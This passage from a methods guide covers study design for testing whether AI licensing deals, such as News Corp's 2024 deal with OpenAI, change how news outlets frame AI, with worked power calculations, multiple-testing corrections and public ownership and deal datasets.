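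The researcher also has to choose when the "before" period ends. Talks may last for months, and an editor who hopes for a deal may become cautious before anyone signs. Excluding the months of negotiation keeps that caution out of the baseline.

### Other OpenAI news in May 2024

News Corp signed with OpenAI on 22 May 2024, nine days after OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-4o. Between those dates, the two leaders of OpenAI's team on controlling future AI resigned, and the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that one of the product's voices sounded like hers.

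If every outlet had reacted to these events in the same way, the comparison would cancel out their effect. But outlets that cover technology closely may have reacted more strongly. Suppose the "before" period is the weeks just before the deal, and the burst of bad news added 4 points to critical coverage at the licensed outlets and 1 point elsewhere. When the news died down, critical coverage would return to normal, falling from 30 to 26 percent at the licensed outlets and from 32 to 31 percent elsewhere. These figures match the table exactly, even though the deal has no effect in this example.

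A "before" period of at least a year would dilute the burst, and leaving out May 2024 would remove most of it. Studying deals signed at other times would also help, though many were signed close together. CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024) reports that the *Financial Times* and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith signed with OpenAI in the same few weeks as News Corp. *The Washington Post* is a better check because it signed in April 2025.

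*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) uses the fact that publishers made the same decision at different times. It compares each publisher that blocked AI companies' software from collecting its pages with publishers that had not blocked it yet or never did. Applied to licensing, this method would compare News Corp's titles in 2024 partly with *The Washington Post*, which had not yet signed a deal but later did. Zhao and Berman also note that Google launched AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2024. Publishers feared losing readers to the summaries, so even outlets with no connection to OpenAI had a new reason to criticise AI companies that month.

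### Why News Corp counts as one owner

According to a list in Capital Brief, OpenAI's deal with News Corp covers 15 named titles, from *The Wall Street Journal* to the *Herald Sun* in Melbourne. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* describes a single agreement with the parent company, so the titles do not provide 15 separate tests of what a deal does. If News Corp had also changed its editorial policy or cut its technology staff that summer, coverage in all 15 could have changed together for that reason.

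Standard statistical tests produce far too many false positives when few units are treated. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) shows this with simulated data in which the treatment has no effect. A test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time did so 84 percent of the time with one treated unit and 100 untreated ones, and 15 percent of the time with five treated units. The test estimates how much treated units vary by comparing them with one another, which is impossible when there is only one.

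Alternatively, the researcher can pretend that each owner without a deal signed one in May 2024 and calculate the "effect" for each. If News Corp shows a larger fall than all 19 other owners in the study, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. This assumes that News Corp's coverage normally fluctuates about as much as the others'. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) offers a test in which the researcher instead states a limit on how much the fluctuations can differ. With either method, one contract cannot provide strong evidence about contracts in general.

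News Corp owns hundreds of newspapers, and Axios' *News Corp. strikes content licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) reports that the deal covers only some of them. The others are a flawed comparison group because OpenAI pays the company that owns them all, so an executive who wanted to please OpenAI could put pressure on any of them.

### How large a difference a study can detect

Suppose a researcher compares 20 funded outlets with 20 unfunded ones, all with different owners. The share of articles with a given frame varies between similar outlets with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The smallest gap that the study can reliably detect is about

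2.8 × 8 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 7.1 points

The square root term depends on the number of outlets in each group, not the number of articles, because articles are clustered within outlets. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which gives the test a 5 percent false alarm rate, and 0.84, which gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

If the true gap were 3 points, this study would detect it only about 22 percent of the time. With so few outlets, an estimated gap has to be at least 5 points to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate would be too large.

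Collecting more articles from each outlet hardly helps. If the frame appears in 20 percent of articles and the researcher reads 100 from each outlet, random variation in which articles are chosen raises the smallest detectable gap to 7.9 points. Reading 1,000 from each lowers it to 7.2. Doubling the number of outlets to 40 per group lowers it to about 5, and detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 112 outlets per group.

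Before-and-after designs need fewer outlets because an outlet usually resembles its own past more than it does other outlets. If changes over time have a standard deviation of only 4 points across outlets, 28 outlets in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 3 points. A study of OpenAI deals alone may not reach that number, since CJR counted nearly 20 media groups that had signed by December 2025. The study could add deals with Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, assuming they affect coverage in similar ways.

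These calculations treat the frame codes as correct, and machine coding errors would make small effects harder still to find.

### Twenty tests

A study of four frames and five predictors has 20 associations to test. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If a researcher finds only one association, such as country predicting the misinformation frame, that is roughly what chance alone would produce. The tests are not fully independent, because they use the same outlets and articles, but false positives remain a serious problem.

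The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each result then has to pass at 0.25 percent instead of 5, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5 percent. However, it raises the detectable gap in the 40-outlet study from 7 points to almost 10. Choosing one main prediction for each predictor leaves five tests, each with a threshold of 1 percent. This gives the same protection with a detectable gap of about 8.6 points. The other 15 associations can still be reported as leads for later studies. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes software that can calculate power for several outcomes at once, but it assumes a randomised experiment, so it will overstate the power of a study of news.

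### What would count for and against each predictor

Researchers can guard against choosing their predictions after seeing the results by preregistering the study, that is, publishing a dated plan before they analyse the data. This is a weaker safeguard for AI coverage than for an experiment, because the articles already exist and the researchers have probably read some of them. The plan should list what they have already looked at. It is even better to test the predictions on articles published after the plan.

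The plan should name the outlets, the set of articles each percentage refers to, the main test for each predictor, the months to leave out around each deal, and the model and prompt for any machine coding. It should also state the smallest effect that would matter. If that effect is 3 points, an estimate of −1 with a margin of 1.5 points is evidence against an important effect, while the same estimate with a margin of 5 points is not evidence either way. Reporting both as "no significant difference" would hide this distinction.

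The table applies this to each predictor, with funding divided into deals and fellowships.

| Predictor | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Similar outlets in different countries frame the same event differently, whichever outlet the researcher leaves out | One dominant outlet produces the whole gap |
| Political leaning | News reports on the left and right differ in which groups they say AI treats unfairly | The gap exists only between commentary sites and reporting |
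| Licensing deal | Criticism of the paying company falls after the deal, but criticism of its rivals does not | Both fall equally, or the fall began long before any talks |
| Fellowship | Fellows' frames change when the fellowship starts, and the newsroom's total changes too | Fellows framed AI in the same way before |
| Beat | Reporters who change desk within an outlet change their frames | They keep the same frames at the new desk |
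| Reporter's background and closeness to AI companies | Reporters with such ties keep their frames when they change outlet, and differ from colleagues on the same desk | They adopt their new colleagues' frames completely |

A result in the right-hand column counts only if the study was large enough to detect the effect. Some results could also support two predictors at once. If a reporter who used to work at an AI company keeps writing about catastrophe at every newsroom she joins, the cause could be what she learned at the company or the friends from there she still talks to.

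### Public data on ownership and deals

A researcher does not have to collect the owners and contracts from scratch.

| Source | What it offers | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Carragher's ownership dataset | Owners of 9,761 news sites worldwide, from Wikipedia and Wikidata | Owners that are out of date |
| Medill's directory | Owners of American newspapers, with past sales | Covers only the United States |
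| State Media Monitor | News outlets under state control | Says nothing about private owners |
| Tow Center's AI Deals and Disputes Tracker | Deals, lawsuits and grants | Only publicly known agreements |
| *Platforms and Publishers* | 100 deals and the 704 news brands they are thought to cover | Last updated in February 2025 |
| Press Gazette's list | Deals and lawsuits by publisher | A running list that changes over time |
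| Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table | Dates and reported terms of major data deals | Mixes news with music, images and other data |

Carragher (2026) tested the ownership data in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* and found that it agreed with the Medill directory on 73.5 percent of the American newspapers in both. Agreement rose to 93.6 percent when either the current or the previous owner counted as correct, so most of the errors come from recent sales. These errors are a minor problem for a map of the industry but a serious one for a before-and-after study, which needs the owner on a particular date. CBS News and CNN, for example, had different owners until Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026.

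*Platforms and Publishers*, an earlier tracker, is still useful because it lists brands, whereas many reports of deals name only the parent company. CJR describes the newer Tow Center tracker, which also covers grants. Checking the newer tracker against Press Gazette and the dates in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas should catch most missing deals, but not those that both sides have kept secret. An outlet with a secret deal would be wrongly placed in the comparison group, making the effect of deals look smaller than it is.

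The end dates of licensing deals are also worth recording. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a September 2026 report that Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI will expire in 2027. Among news publishers, News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI ends in 2029. If payment has softened an outlet's coverage, criticism should return when the payments end, unless the editors hope for a renewal.
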